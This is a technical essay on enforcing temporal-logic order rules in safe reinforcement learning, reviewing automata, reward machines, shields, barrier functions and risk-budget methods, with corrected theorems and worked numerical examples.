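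The general result, for an episode with steps 0 to H and costs that are never negative, is

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴc_H ≤ ξ exactly when cₕ ≤ ηₕ at every step h.

To prove it, write the budget as ηₕ = γ⁻ʰ(ξ − the discounted costs before step h). Multiplying cₕ ≤ ηₕ by γʰ and moving the earlier costs to the left gives

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γʰcₕ ≤ ξ.

The condition at step h therefore means that the running total, including step h, is within the limit. At the last step, this condition is the limit on the whole episode. Conversely, if the final total is within the limit, so is every earlier one, because non-negative costs cannot reduce the total.

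In the printed lemma, the sum stops one step too early, at h − 1, although the proof uses the full sum. This matters in the example, where the costs before step 3 add up to exactly 3, which is within the limit, but the cost at step 3 takes the total over it.

The assumption about negative costs also matters. If the limit is 1 and the costs are 2 and then −1, the final total is within the limit, but the running total exceeds it at the first step. The budget test would therefore reject some trajectories that satisfy the signed cost limits discussed earlier.

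Wachi and colleagues use the lemma to argue that limits on cumulative cost are special cases of limits on single steps. Whether this is exactly true depends on what the state contains. Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips, each from a different state. On each trip it chooses between a fast route with a cost of 1 and a slow route with no cost. The total cost must not exceed 1 in any episode, so the robot may take the fast route on either trip but not on both.

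Suppose the designer replaces this limit with a fixed limit for each trip. Because fast-slow and slow-fast are both acceptable, each trip's limit must allow the fast route. The two limits together therefore allow fast-fast, whatever cost function the designer chooses.

Wachi and colleagues avoid this by setting each step's limit to the remaining budget. The limit for the second trip is then 0 if the first trip was fast and 1 if it was slow. But their definition requires the limits to be fixed numbers, even when they differ between steps, and this limit depends on history. The transformation is exact if the state includes the remaining budget. Otherwise, the result isn't the problem they defined.

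Their argument for expected costs has a similar gap, because the new limit depends on the policy. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of taking the fast route on the two trips, an expected total of at most 1 means p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Fixed limits on each trip constrain p₁ and p₂ independently, so if they allow (1, 0) and (0, 1), they also allow (1, 1), which has a total of 2. The designer can fix this by putting the running total in the state and limiting its expected value at the end of the episode.

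Adding a budget to the state therefore works the same way as adding a record of having visited A. If costs are whole numbers, there is no discounting and the limit is 3, the budget is a finite automaton with states 3, 2, 1, 0 and "overspent". With fractional costs or discounting, the budget can take so many values that the designer has to treat it as a continuous variable.

### How much memory a rule needs

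The amount of memory a rule requires is easy to misjudge. Suppose a robot must visit ten places in a fixed order and may not enter any of them before its turn. The automaton needs only 12 states, one for each possible number of completed places, from 0 to 10, and one to record that the robot has broken the rule.

If the robot may visit the ten places in any order, the automaton must record which ones the robot has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. No smaller automaton works, because any two different sets need separate states. Some place belongs to only one of the two sets, and if the robot now visits the other nine places, it completes the mission from that set but not from the other. Allowing any order thus multiplies the number of states by about 85.

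Several order rules together can require an automaton that is just as large. A courier who must collect each of ten parcels before visiting its customer has ten separate rules of the form "no B before A". The automaton must record which parcels the courier has collected, so it needs 1,024 states, plus one for a violation. Lenaers and van Otterlo likewise warn that products grow quickly with the number of formulas. On a map with 10,000 cells, the product has up to 120,000 states for the ten places in a fixed order and about 10 million for the ten parcels.

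A short formula can also need a large automaton. Take the rule that the robot may be in B only if it was in A exactly k steps earlier, apart from the first k steps, when B is unrestricted. In LTL this is

G(¬A → X…X ¬B), with k next operators.

Each extra step adds one symbol to the formula but doubles the number of histories the automaton must distinguish, because it has to record whether the robot was in A at each of the last k steps. For k = 10, it needs 1,024 states plus one for a violation.

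In the worst case the growth is even faster. The usual translation first turns a formula of length n into an automaton with up to roughly 2ⁿ states, in which the same label can lead from one state to several others. Making this automaton deterministic means tracking the set of states it could be in, and there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Ordinary rules usually need far fewer states. For example, the formula ¬B W A has four symbols, and its automaton has three states.

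Deadlines also add states, because the automaton has to count steps. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two rules in *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. The first required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit, which took five automaton states. The second required only that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, but it took 31 states.

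A single deadline of 600 steps for a whole mission multiplies the number of states by up to about 600. The 12 states for ten places in a fixed order become about 7,200, and the 1,024 for any order become about 614,000. If there are instead ten separate deadlines and each needs its own automaton with 31 states, there are up to 31¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10¹⁴.

These numbers overstate how much an agent has to learn. The robot moves in the same way whatever the automaton's state, so the agent can use what it has learned about a cell in every copy of that cell. When the robot moves from S to A while the automaton is "waiting", the agent can also work out what would have happened if the automaton had been "broken" or "cleared", and update its estimates for all three cases from that one step. Goodall and Belardinelli credit this technique, known as counterfactual experience, to research on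 reward machines. Lenaers and van Otterlo reduce the work in another way, by building the product incrementally as the agent learns.

With camera images or other complex observations, a neural network can supply the memory. In the *Seaquest* experiments, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned to predict violations without using an explicit product. The memory is only an estimate, so any safety guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

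### Reward machines and worlds that remember

Researchers have used the same construction to specify goals. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the term in 2018. Goodall and Belardinelli say this research is mainly about specifying tasks, and note that simple reward machines can also encode rewards for learning regular safety properties.

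For the three-cell robot, the machine could be the automaton for "no B before A" with a reward of 10 for each step that ends in (B, cleared). At γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to B now earns 0 instead of 100, and a robot that visits A first still earns 81. An agent that maximises its return therefore completes the mission.

Adding memory also works for Abel and colleagues' example, where the agent acts once in each of two states and must use each action exactly once. If the second state also records the first action, the designer can reward the agent for choosing the other one. Both good trajectories then have a higher return than either bad one. Abel and colleagues asked whether history-dependent rewards would require changing the state space, and recording the first action is one way to change it.

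Lenaers and van Otterlo describe a more general model in which the designer lists pairs of a formula and a reward. At each step, the agent receives the reward for every formula that its history satisfies. Adding one automaton per formula turns the problem back into an MDP. The designer still has to decide whether the agent can collect each reward once or repeatedly. For example, if the robot kept receiving the reward for a completed delivery at every later step, it could stop working after the first delivery.

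In a regular decision process, history can affect transitions as well as rewards. Lenaers and van Otterlo describe an agent in a three-by-three grid. When the agent goes east from the bottom middle cell, it normally reaches the bottom right cell with probability 1. If it entered the bottom middle cell by going east from the bottom left, the probability falls to 0.1. (These values follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper swaps them when applying them to two sample routes.) The current cell is therefore not enough to predict the next one, and the Markov assumption fails until the designer adds memory.

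The pressure cooker is a similar case if the model leaves out the pressure. The result of opening the lid then depends on whether someone released the steam earlier. An agent could in principle notice that the same action in the same apparent state leads to different results, and infer that the state is missing something.

Data about the three-cell robot's movements cannot reveal the need to remember a visit to A, because the robot moves the same way whether or not it has been there. That information has to come from a person who states the order rule or judges examples, or from a reward or cost that depends on the rule.

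### When the labels or the rule are wrong

Adding memory therefore depends on a correct rule and correct labels, which the construction can't supply. If either is wrong, the product may have no unsafe states even while the robot does exactly what the designer wanted to prevent.

State constraints have the same weakness, since a robot with a faulty map also drives into walls, but memory makes some errors last longer. If a detector wrongly reports that the robot is in A, the automaton changes to "cleared" and never changes back, whereas a distance sensor's next reading can correct a wrong one.

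If the detector makes this mistake with probability 1% at each step, independently, while the robot waits at S, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After a false report, the agent treats B as permitted although it has never been to A. A missed visit is less dangerous, because the automaton stays at "waiting" and the agent only has to return to A. A designer who can adjust the detector should therefore prefer missed visits to false reports of A. For B, the designer should prefer false reports, because an agent that fails to recognise B may enter it.

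The equivalence still lets us bound the probability of a violation when the labels are imperfect. Let ε be the probability that the automaton, reading the reported labels, reaches "broken", and let δ be the probability of at least one labelling error in an episode. An episode that breaks the rule without the automaton reaching "broken" must contain a labelling error, so the probability of a violation is at most ε + δ. With the faulty detector, δ is at least 0.63 for an episode in which the robot waits 100 steps, so the bound is at least 0.63 however small ε is.

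An error in the rule can't be bounded this way. A product built from the faulty kitchen-and-office formula, F(kitchen ∧ F office), would enforce that formula perfectly and still permit the wrong order.

### Learning the rule from labelled examples

Even if nobody can write the rule down, an expert may be able to recognise safe and unsafe trajectories. Yifru and Baheri (2023), in *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a rule from such judgements while also learning a policy. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, which resembles LTL, but its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as position or speed, and its operators can carry time limits. It also gives each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The larger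 the margin, the further the value is from zero.

The agent had to reach a goal on a grid under a time constraint, without knowing the goal's location or the constraint. The procedure started with 1,000 random trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. An evolutionary algorithm generated formulas, discarded the half that were worst at separating the two groups, and varied the rest. Another algorithm trained a policy to satisfy the best formula. New trajectories from this policy were then labelled, and the process repeated.

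| Grid | Unsafe trajectories, first round | Unsafe trajectories, last round | Error rate of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 10 × 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 6% |

This shows that a program can learn a rule about timing, including its form, at least in small environments. The results get worse as the grid grows, and the largest grid has only 100 cells. During the repeated rounds, a program that knew the true rule supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when an expert makes mistakes. The paper's argument that the process converges is circular, because it shows only that the rule converges if the policy does and that the policy converges if the rule does.

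*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) used simulated robots with continuous movement. The designer supplies the form of the rule, and the program learns only the numbers in it. Training started with ten safe and ten unsafe trajectories, and in each round an automatic substitute for the expert labelled 50 more. It took between 6 and 17 rounds on average, depending on the task, or roughly 300 to 850 new labels.

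In one task, a simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit of 3.2096. The program learned a limit of 3.3521, which is about 4% too high, so a robot that obeyed the learned rule could still break the true one. The learned rule classified all the labelled trajectories correctly, so none of them can have had a top speed between the two limits. Despite the error, the trained policy stayed mostly below the true limit, with an average of 0.62 violations per episode.

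In a harder task, the program had to locate eight hazards, which meant learning sixteen coordinates. The final policy had 24.3 violations per episode, compared with 4.9 for a policy trained with the true rule and 48.8 for one trained with no rule. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. All three of its tasks have rules about single states (boundaries, hazards and a speed limit), so the experiments provide no evidence that the method can learn an order rule.

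### Learning from demonstrations and from language

An automaton for a task can also be learned from demonstrations. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral. The method arranges label sequences recorded on earlier missions in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch, and then merges parts of the tree that appear to play the same role. The resulting automaton also accepts sequences that nobody demonstrated. The method gives each transition a probability based on how often the demonstrators made it, and treats these probabilities as preferences.

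Learning the automaton directly avoids translating a formula into an automaton that may be enormous. But merging can also create unsafe sequences. Watanabe and colleagues therefore require a person to write a separate safety rule, such as "leave the coral within one step". They run its automaton alongside the tree and merge two parts only if the safety automaton is in the same state in both. If no demonstration breaks the safety rule, the learned task can't break it either. Deleting the unsafe sequences afterwards would be simpler, but it would change the probabilities of the remaining ones and so distort the preferences.

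The guarantee covers the rule that the person wrote, not the part that the program learned. Successful demonstrations alone can't show whether an order is required. If every recorded robot went to A and then B, the demonstrators may have been following a rule, or A may have been closer. An automaton that accepts only this order fits the data, but so does one that accepts either order. To tell them apart, the program needs a demonstration in the other order, a trajectory marked as a failure, or an explicit rule.

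People could also state constraints in ordinary language. Wachi and colleagues cite work from 2021 that does this, and consider the approach promising because language models have improved so much. The designer would not have to write formulas, but the agent would still need to connect the words to places and remember the relevant events. The wording may also be ambiguous, as "visit A and then B" is. On the lax reading, a robot that enters B first can still succeed, so the automaton has no "broken" state.

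## Keeping an order rule while still learning

In the three-cell example, the designer could enforce "no B before A" by deleting one action from the product. This works because the designer already knows where that action leads, but a learning agent usually doesn't know this.

Every method that protects the agent from the first episode onward therefore needs some outside information about the environment. The methods differ in how much information they need and in whether they rule out violations or only make them unlikely.

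### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues add a component called a shield, which stops the agent from taking actions that could break a safety rule. The designer supplies two automata. One monitors the rule, and the other, called the abstraction, describes how the environment may respond to each action. The abstraction can be coarse and contains no probabilities, but it must allow for everything that can happen in the environment.

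An algorithm then computes the shield by solving a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of positions from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The algorithm finds this region by the repeated deletion described earlier, this time removing positions from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in the winning region.

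The paper's water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The rule's automaton has six states and the abstraction has 100 water levels, which gives 600 combinations. The game has a position for each combination, plus one for a violation and one for behaviour that contradicts the abstraction, for a total of 602.

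The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the rule's upper limit is 99. It also stops the agent from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres and the lower limit is 1. The agent does not have to flood the tank to learn these limits.

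A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the agent proposes a ranking instead, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. Post-posed shields work even with a policy that nobody can retrain. But the agent may go on proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

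For an order rule, the agent should also see the automaton's state. At S, the shield blocks the move to the right before the visit to A and allows it afterwards. If the agent saw only its cell, the same choice would seem to have different effects at different times. The paper's argument that learning still converges therefore assumes that the agent can see the shield's state, except in simple cases where the shield needs no memory.

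The guarantee holds from the first step and for any learning algorithm, provided that the abstraction is correct. The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

However, the game ignores how likely each outcome is, so the shield treats a very rare accident like a common one. The robot from the previous section slips into B with probability 0.1 when it tries to go left from S, so the shield blocks going left as well as going right. If the robot can reliably stay at S, it stays there forever, which keeps the rule but never completes the mission. If staying could also end in B, the start is outside the winning region and no shield exists.

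### What the shielding experiments tested

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a driving task, the video game *Seaquest* and the water tank. In both grid worlds, the robot earned its reward by visiting coloured regions in a fixed order. The shield enforced separate rules, which prevented crashes and, in one grid, stopped the robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The experiments therefore show that shields can enforce rules about timing, such as those for the bomb and the valve, but none of them tested a shield that enforced the order of visits.

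In the grid worlds, only agents without a shield received negative rewards. The driving agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the agent with one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about oxygen and divers without changing the agent's performance. The shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A real robot would have to get such information from its sensors, which would introduce the labelling errors discussed earlier.

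Computing the shields took at most about two seconds, but the abstractions were small. The positions of the game include every combination of a rule state and an abstraction state, and according to the paper, shields can become large when the rule and the abstraction are complex.

### Barrier functions that change with the automaton

A game with finitely many states is an awkward model for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. In 2019, Li and Belta combined temporal logic with control barrier functions. An automaton tracks the rule, and barrier functions keep the robot away from regions where the automaton's next transition would violate it. Related functions guide the robot towards the next part of the task, and reinforcement learning handles what the designer doesn't know about the environment.

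For "no B before A", the designer could use the distance to B minus the robot's stopping distance as the barrier function while the automaton is "waiting". Once the robot reaches A, the automaton changes to "cleared" and the robot may enter B.

This switch is easy because it only removes a restriction, whereas a rule such as "after visiting A, never enter B" adds one. If B is just beyond A, a fast robot may be unable to stop in time when the restriction begins. The designer then has to limit the robot's speed before it reaches A, so the barrier functions for different stages of a mission have to be compatible. Like barrier functions in general, the method also requires an accurate model of how the robot moves.

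### A required probability of finishing in time

A shield that enforces "no B before A" doesn't ensure that the robot completes its mission. The algorithm by Aksaray and colleagues is designed to complete the mission by a deadline with at least a required probability p. It requires a list of the possible next states for each action, and which of them occur with probability at least 1 − ε, but not the exact transition probabilities. Below, "accident" means any other outcome.

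The algorithm first builds a time-product MDP, whose states combine the original state, the automaton's state and the time. It then calculates the distance d from each state to acceptance, the smallest number of likely transitions needed to complete the task. A fallback policy always chooses the action likely to reduce this distance by 1.

The paper assumes that an accident increases the distance by at most 1. An accident therefore costs two steps, the one that the agent loses and another to make up the lost ground. With k steps left, the fallback policy can afford m = ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ accidents, where the brackets mean rounding down. Its probability of finishing in time is therefore at least

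Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m.

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k steps are accidents. Suppose the accident rate is 0.1, there are ten steps left and the distance is 6. The agent can afford two accidents, so the bound is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 ≈ 0.93.

At a distance of 7 or 8, it can tolerate only one accident, and the bound falls to 0.74. At 9 or 10, it can tolerate none, and the bound is 0.35.

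Before learning begins, the algorithm checks this bound at the worst state each action could lead to, and removes the action if the bound is below p. Suppose the agent is at distance 6 with eleven steps left, and any move could go wrong and leave it at distance 7 with ten steps left, where the bound is 0.74. If p is 0.7, the agent keeps all its actions and may explore. If p is 0.9, the algorithm removes all of them and the agent follows the fallback policy.

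The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The agent chooses freely among the remaining actions.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot repair

The assumption about distance excludes some order rules. If entering B before A makes the mission permanently impossible, the distance to acceptance becomes infinite, but the theorem allows it to increase by at most 1. The result therefore covers "visit A and then B" only if the rule permits visiting B before A as well.

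To enforce the strict reading, a designer could first delete every action that might lead into B too early, then apply the theorem to the remaining model. This works if the robot moves reliably near B. It fails if every move might take the robot into any neighbouring cell, as in the paper's simulation. No action in a cell next to B would then be safe, so the designer would have to delete those cells, then the cells next to them, and so on until nothing was left.

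The theorem also has a gap. According to the theorem, if the bound at the start of each episode is at least p, the agent completes the task with probability at least p. The proof groups episodes by the last step at which the agent chose freely, then applies the bound to the fallback policy. But whether the agent gets to choose freely again depends on luck. After several successful moves it has spare time, which the algorithm lets it use up by exploring, but after an accident it has no spare time to make up for the loss.

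A row of nine cells shows the problem. The robot starts at one end and must reach the other, eight moves away, within ten steps. Each move has a 0.1 probability of going the wrong way, or of leaving the robot in place if a wall blocks that way. The required probability of success is 0.73, and the bound at the start is 0.736, so the theorem applies. The fallback policy alone succeeds with probability 0.75. But if the robot arrives next to the goal with three steps left, the algorithm lets it explore again. If it always tries to step away from the goal at that point, perhaps for a reward in that direction, its overall probability of success falls to 0.68.

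A simple fix is for the agent to keep following the fallback policy, once it has switched to it, until it completes the task. The guarantee then holds because the bound is still at least p when the agent first switches, but the agent explores less.

### The drone simulation

In the paper's simulation, the delivery drone moves on an 8 by 8 grid and earns rewards for monitoring. It can stay in place or move in any of eight directions, and each action has its intended result with probability 0.9. In every 62-step episode, it has to go to a pick-up point, then to either of two delivery points, and then back to base.

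When the required probability was 0.7, the drone completed the task in 341,060 of 400,000 episodes, or 85.3%. It completed the task in the first episode and later learned to use the other delivery point because that route earned more reward. An agent with no constraint flew to the area with the highest reward.

Aksaray and colleagues also trained an ordinary learner that received a reward only for completing the task. It succeeded in 35.8% of its episodes. This figure covers all of training, including the early episodes when the learner knew almost nothing, so the comparison shows how much the constraint helps during learning rather than how good the final policy was.

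The guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the rule, in which the time windows can stretch. The original rule gives the drone 20 steps for each leg of the trip. In the relaxed version, the drone may take 30 steps to reach the pick-up point if it still finishes the trip within 62 steps. The guarantee covers the order of the stops and the final deadline, but not the separate deadline for each stop.

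Another experiment varied the required probability and the algorithm's assumed accident rate, while the true accident rate stayed at 0.1. Each cell of the table gives the success rate over training and the average reward in the last 5,000 episodes.

| Assumed accident rate | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.1%, reward 205.8 | 69.0%, reward 195.9 | 83.9%, reward 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, reward 175.4 | 90.2%, reward 176.7 | 95.5%, reward 155.5 |
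| 0.20 | 93.6%, reward 141.6 | 98.1%, reward 144.1 | 99.0%, reward 130.6 |

The success rate was above the required probability in every case. Overestimating the accident rate made the drone more cautious, and the most cautious setting earned over a third less reward than the least cautious. The paper says that raising p reduces the reward. This was the overall trend, although the reward rose slightly in two cases when p increased from 0.5 to 0.6.

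The last experiment used longer episodes. The MDP without time had 154 states throughout, because the relaxed automaton doesn't depend on the length of the time windows. Adding the time gave 9,548 states for episodes of 62 steps and 18,788 for 122 steps. The number of states grew in proportion to episode length, but the time to build the model rose faster, from 3.4 to 22.7 seconds. The success rates were between 95% and 97%, above the required probability for these runs, which the paper gives as 0.7 in one place and 0.85 in another.

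### A shield with a learned backup policy

The fallback policy above needs information about which transitions are likely. In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, the agent learns its fallback policy instead. RECREG handles any regular safety property, including the strict rule "no B before A".

The agent learns a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, both on the product MDP. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If the estimate is below that step's risk allowance, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

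If a robot crossing a corridor beside B has a 0.5% risk of slipping into B, the safety game would forbid the crossing, but RECREG permits it if that step's allowance is 1%.

The agent also needs to learn from rejected actions, or the task policy may keep proposing them. RECREG gives each rejected action a value of 0. Rewards in the paper's theory are never negative, so a rejected action never has a higher value than a permitted one.

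The method has three modes, which require different amounts of prior knowledge:

- In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities. The program computes the safest possible backup policy before learning begins, so the shield works from the first episode.
- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happens. The shield becomes reliable once these estimates are accurate enough.
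- In the model-free mode, the agent estimates the risk of each action directly, without a model of the environment.

For the last two modes, the paper assumes that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, H. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop or a submarine running out of oxygen, but not for every environment.

The model-based guarantee also requires a lot of data. The agent has to try every action in every state a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ), where ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, the part before the logarithm is 100 million. Because the agent has to try dangerous actions too, it may break the rule many times while collecting the data.

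An order rule can make this less harmful than a cliff would. The count covers the original states, without the automaton, so once the robot has been to A, it can learn what happens when it goes right from S without breaking the rule. There is never a safe time to learn what happens at the edge of a cliff. But the robot has to reach A first, and if it doesn't know where its actions lead, it may enter B on the way.

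### What the risk budget covers

RECREG's main theorem concerns the total risk. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of a violation in an episode, and let ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the allowances for each step. The theorem says that the agent keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − ε if two conditions hold:

- the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε, and
- the allowances add up to at most ε.

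This proof has nearly the same flaw as the one for the drone. It also groups trajectories by the last step at which the task policy acted, and it assumes that the risk at each earlier step was below that step's allowance. But the backup policy takes over when the proposed action is too risky, and its action may also exceed the allowance.

For example, take an episode of ten steps with ε = 0.1 and an allowance of 0.01 per step. At the first step, every action has a 9% risk of a violation, so the backup policy acts. Its risk is below 10%, as the theorem requires. If the agent survives, it reaches a place where the backup policy is perfectly safe, and the task policy then takes an action with a 0.9% risk at each of the nine remaining steps. The total probability of a violation is

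1 − 0.91 × 0.991⁹ ≈ 0.16,

which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

A weaker guarantee holds, which is that the total risk stays below 2ε. Following the backup policy leaves the expected risk unchanged, and each action of the task policy adds at most its allowance, so the total risk is at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the allowances. To stay within ε, a designer can subtract the starting risk from the budget before dividing up the rest. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the original theorem is correct.

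Goodall and Belardinelli find equal allowances too cautious in practice. They start with the whole budget, subtract only the immediate risk of each action, and adjust the remainder to reflect that the agent has survived. These allowances can add up to far more than ε, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The experiments therefore have to show whether this method is safe enough.

### Results for the recovery-based shield

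The tabular experiments used small environments, such as grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with rules ranging from simple bans on states to ones that need an automaton. The paper reports that RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases and fell short mainly in the larger environments. The other methods, including constrained policy optimisation, were less consistent. These results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't measure violations earlier in training.

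The next table compares the exact mode with ProbShield, a 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall. Both require the transition probabilities, but ProbShield divides the risk among the possible next states. This is more precise and gives the agent a more complicated set of actions to learn.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety, return | ProbShield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
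| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

RECREG achieved a higher return in all four environments. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one environment, but within the reported margins of error. In media streaming, RECREG also had a higher risk, so its higher return there doesn't show that it makes better use of the same budget.

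For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the method with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of the environment and trains the agent inside it. The shield uses this model to simulate what would happen after a proposed action. In *Seaquest*, the agent earned more reward than two other safety methods based on DreamerV3 and had a low violation rate.

The *Seaquest* rule without a deadline was a weak test because an agent that plays well mostly keeps it anyway, and DreamerV3 without any constraint also had few violations. The rule with the 30-step deadline is more informative. For both rules, no theorem guarantees that the neural model is accurate at the start of training.

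### Learning what is safe at each stage

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) needs still less prior knowledge. It requires a rule and its labels, but no abstraction, map or backup policy. The goal is a good final policy for a robot with continuous movement.

The method translates the rule into an automaton. For each of the automaton's states, it extracts a safety condition, which the robot must meet to avoid a transition from which the automaton can never recover, and a list of places that would take the automaton to the next stage. For the three-cell mission, the safety condition in "waiting" is to stay out of B and the next place is A. In "cleared", there is no safety condition and the next place is B.

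The agent then learns two functions. One estimates the reward that will follow an action. The other estimates the smallest safety margin that will follow it, which is negative if the agent will break the rule. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive estimated margin.

The margin works much like the value in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If c is the current margin and Q′ is the estimate for the next step, the agent trains the current estimate towards

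γ min{c, Q′} + (1 − γ)c.

As training continues, γ approaches 1 and the formula approaches min{c, Q′}, the smaller of the present margin and the smallest future one.

Reward is rare in such tasks because the agent earns it only after completing several stages. The method therefore uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt to reach one place as a successful attempt to reach the place where the robot ended up.

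The experiments compared the method with two others on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. One used reward machines with additional rewards for progress and ended an attempt when the robot broke the rule. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learned a separate policy for each place and penalized each unsafe step by 1,000. The table shows the final policies' success rates for the point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot, in that order.

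| Task | New method | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one place, then another | 84%, 100%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 91% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| Reach a place and always avoid a region | 100%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 15%, 9% | 4%, 3%, 4% |
| Avoid a region until reaching one place, then go to another | 60%, 98%, 88% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 0%, 0% |

The last task is the closest to an order rule, because the robot may enter the forbidden region only after it has reached the first place. The new method was the only one that learned this task reliably on the quadcopter and the four-legged robot. On the point mass, its five training runs had a mean success rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is possible only if three runs produced policies that always succeeded and two produced policies that always failed.

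On simple sequences without a safety condition, the Logical Options Framework did about as well as the new method, and better on the point mass. The new method's advantage is clearest when the robot has to avoid something. To find out why, Manganaris and colleagues replaced the smallest safety margin with a discounted sum of costs. The success rate on tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even after they tried four cost limits. In their experiments, learning whether a violation would occur was much easier than learning how much cost would accumulate.

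They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three places in order without touching the walls or table of a cabinet. They trained it in a simulator that matched the cabinet exactly, so mistakes did no damage. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then used it on a real arm.

That precaution matters because the method offers no explicit guarantee during learning. Its estimates start out uninformed, and the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. The paper proves that, in a finite environment and with suitable learning rates, the estimates eventually converge to those of the best policy that keeps the rule, if such a policy exists, but the proof does not limit the number of violations before then. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same criticism, although they describe the method as relying on reward shaping and penalties and omit its separate safety function.

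### Assumptions and guarantees compared

The table includes the corrections to the two theorems.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Guarantee | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game | The rule and an abstraction that allows for everything that can happen | No violations, if the start is in the winning region | From the first step |
| Barrier functions with an automaton | The rule, an accurate model of the robot's movement and compatible barrier functions | No violations, if the robot starts in the safe set | From the first step |
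| Lower bound on finishing in time | A rule with a deadline, the possible and likely results of each action, and an environment where the agent can repair its mistakes | The required probability of success for the relaxed rule, if the agent doesn't resume exploring before it finishes | From the first episode |
| Recovery-based shield, exact mode | The rule, the transition probabilities and a risk budget | Total risk no higher than the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the allowances | From the first episode |
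| Recovery-based shield, model-based mode | The rule, a risk budget and a limit on how long danger can stay hidden | The same limit on risk, with high probability | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Recovery-based shield, model-free mode | The same as for the model-based mode | The same limit on risk | Once the estimates have converged |
| Learned safety margin | The rule and its labels | Convergence to the best policy that keeps the rule, in a finite environment | In the limit of unlimited training |

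## Rules without a deadline and the limits of learning from samples

Several of the guarantees compared above apply only after the agent has collected enough data. If the rule has no deadline, it may be impossible to say how much is enough.

Suppose a robot works in a corridor beside B and slips into B with probability 0.0001 at each step. An engineer who watches 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of seeing no slip, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and may conclude that the corridor is safe. If the robot's task takes 100 steps, this mistake matters little, because the robot slips in only about 1% of attempts. But a robot that works in the corridor forever eventually slips with probability 1.

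### Probably approximately correct learning

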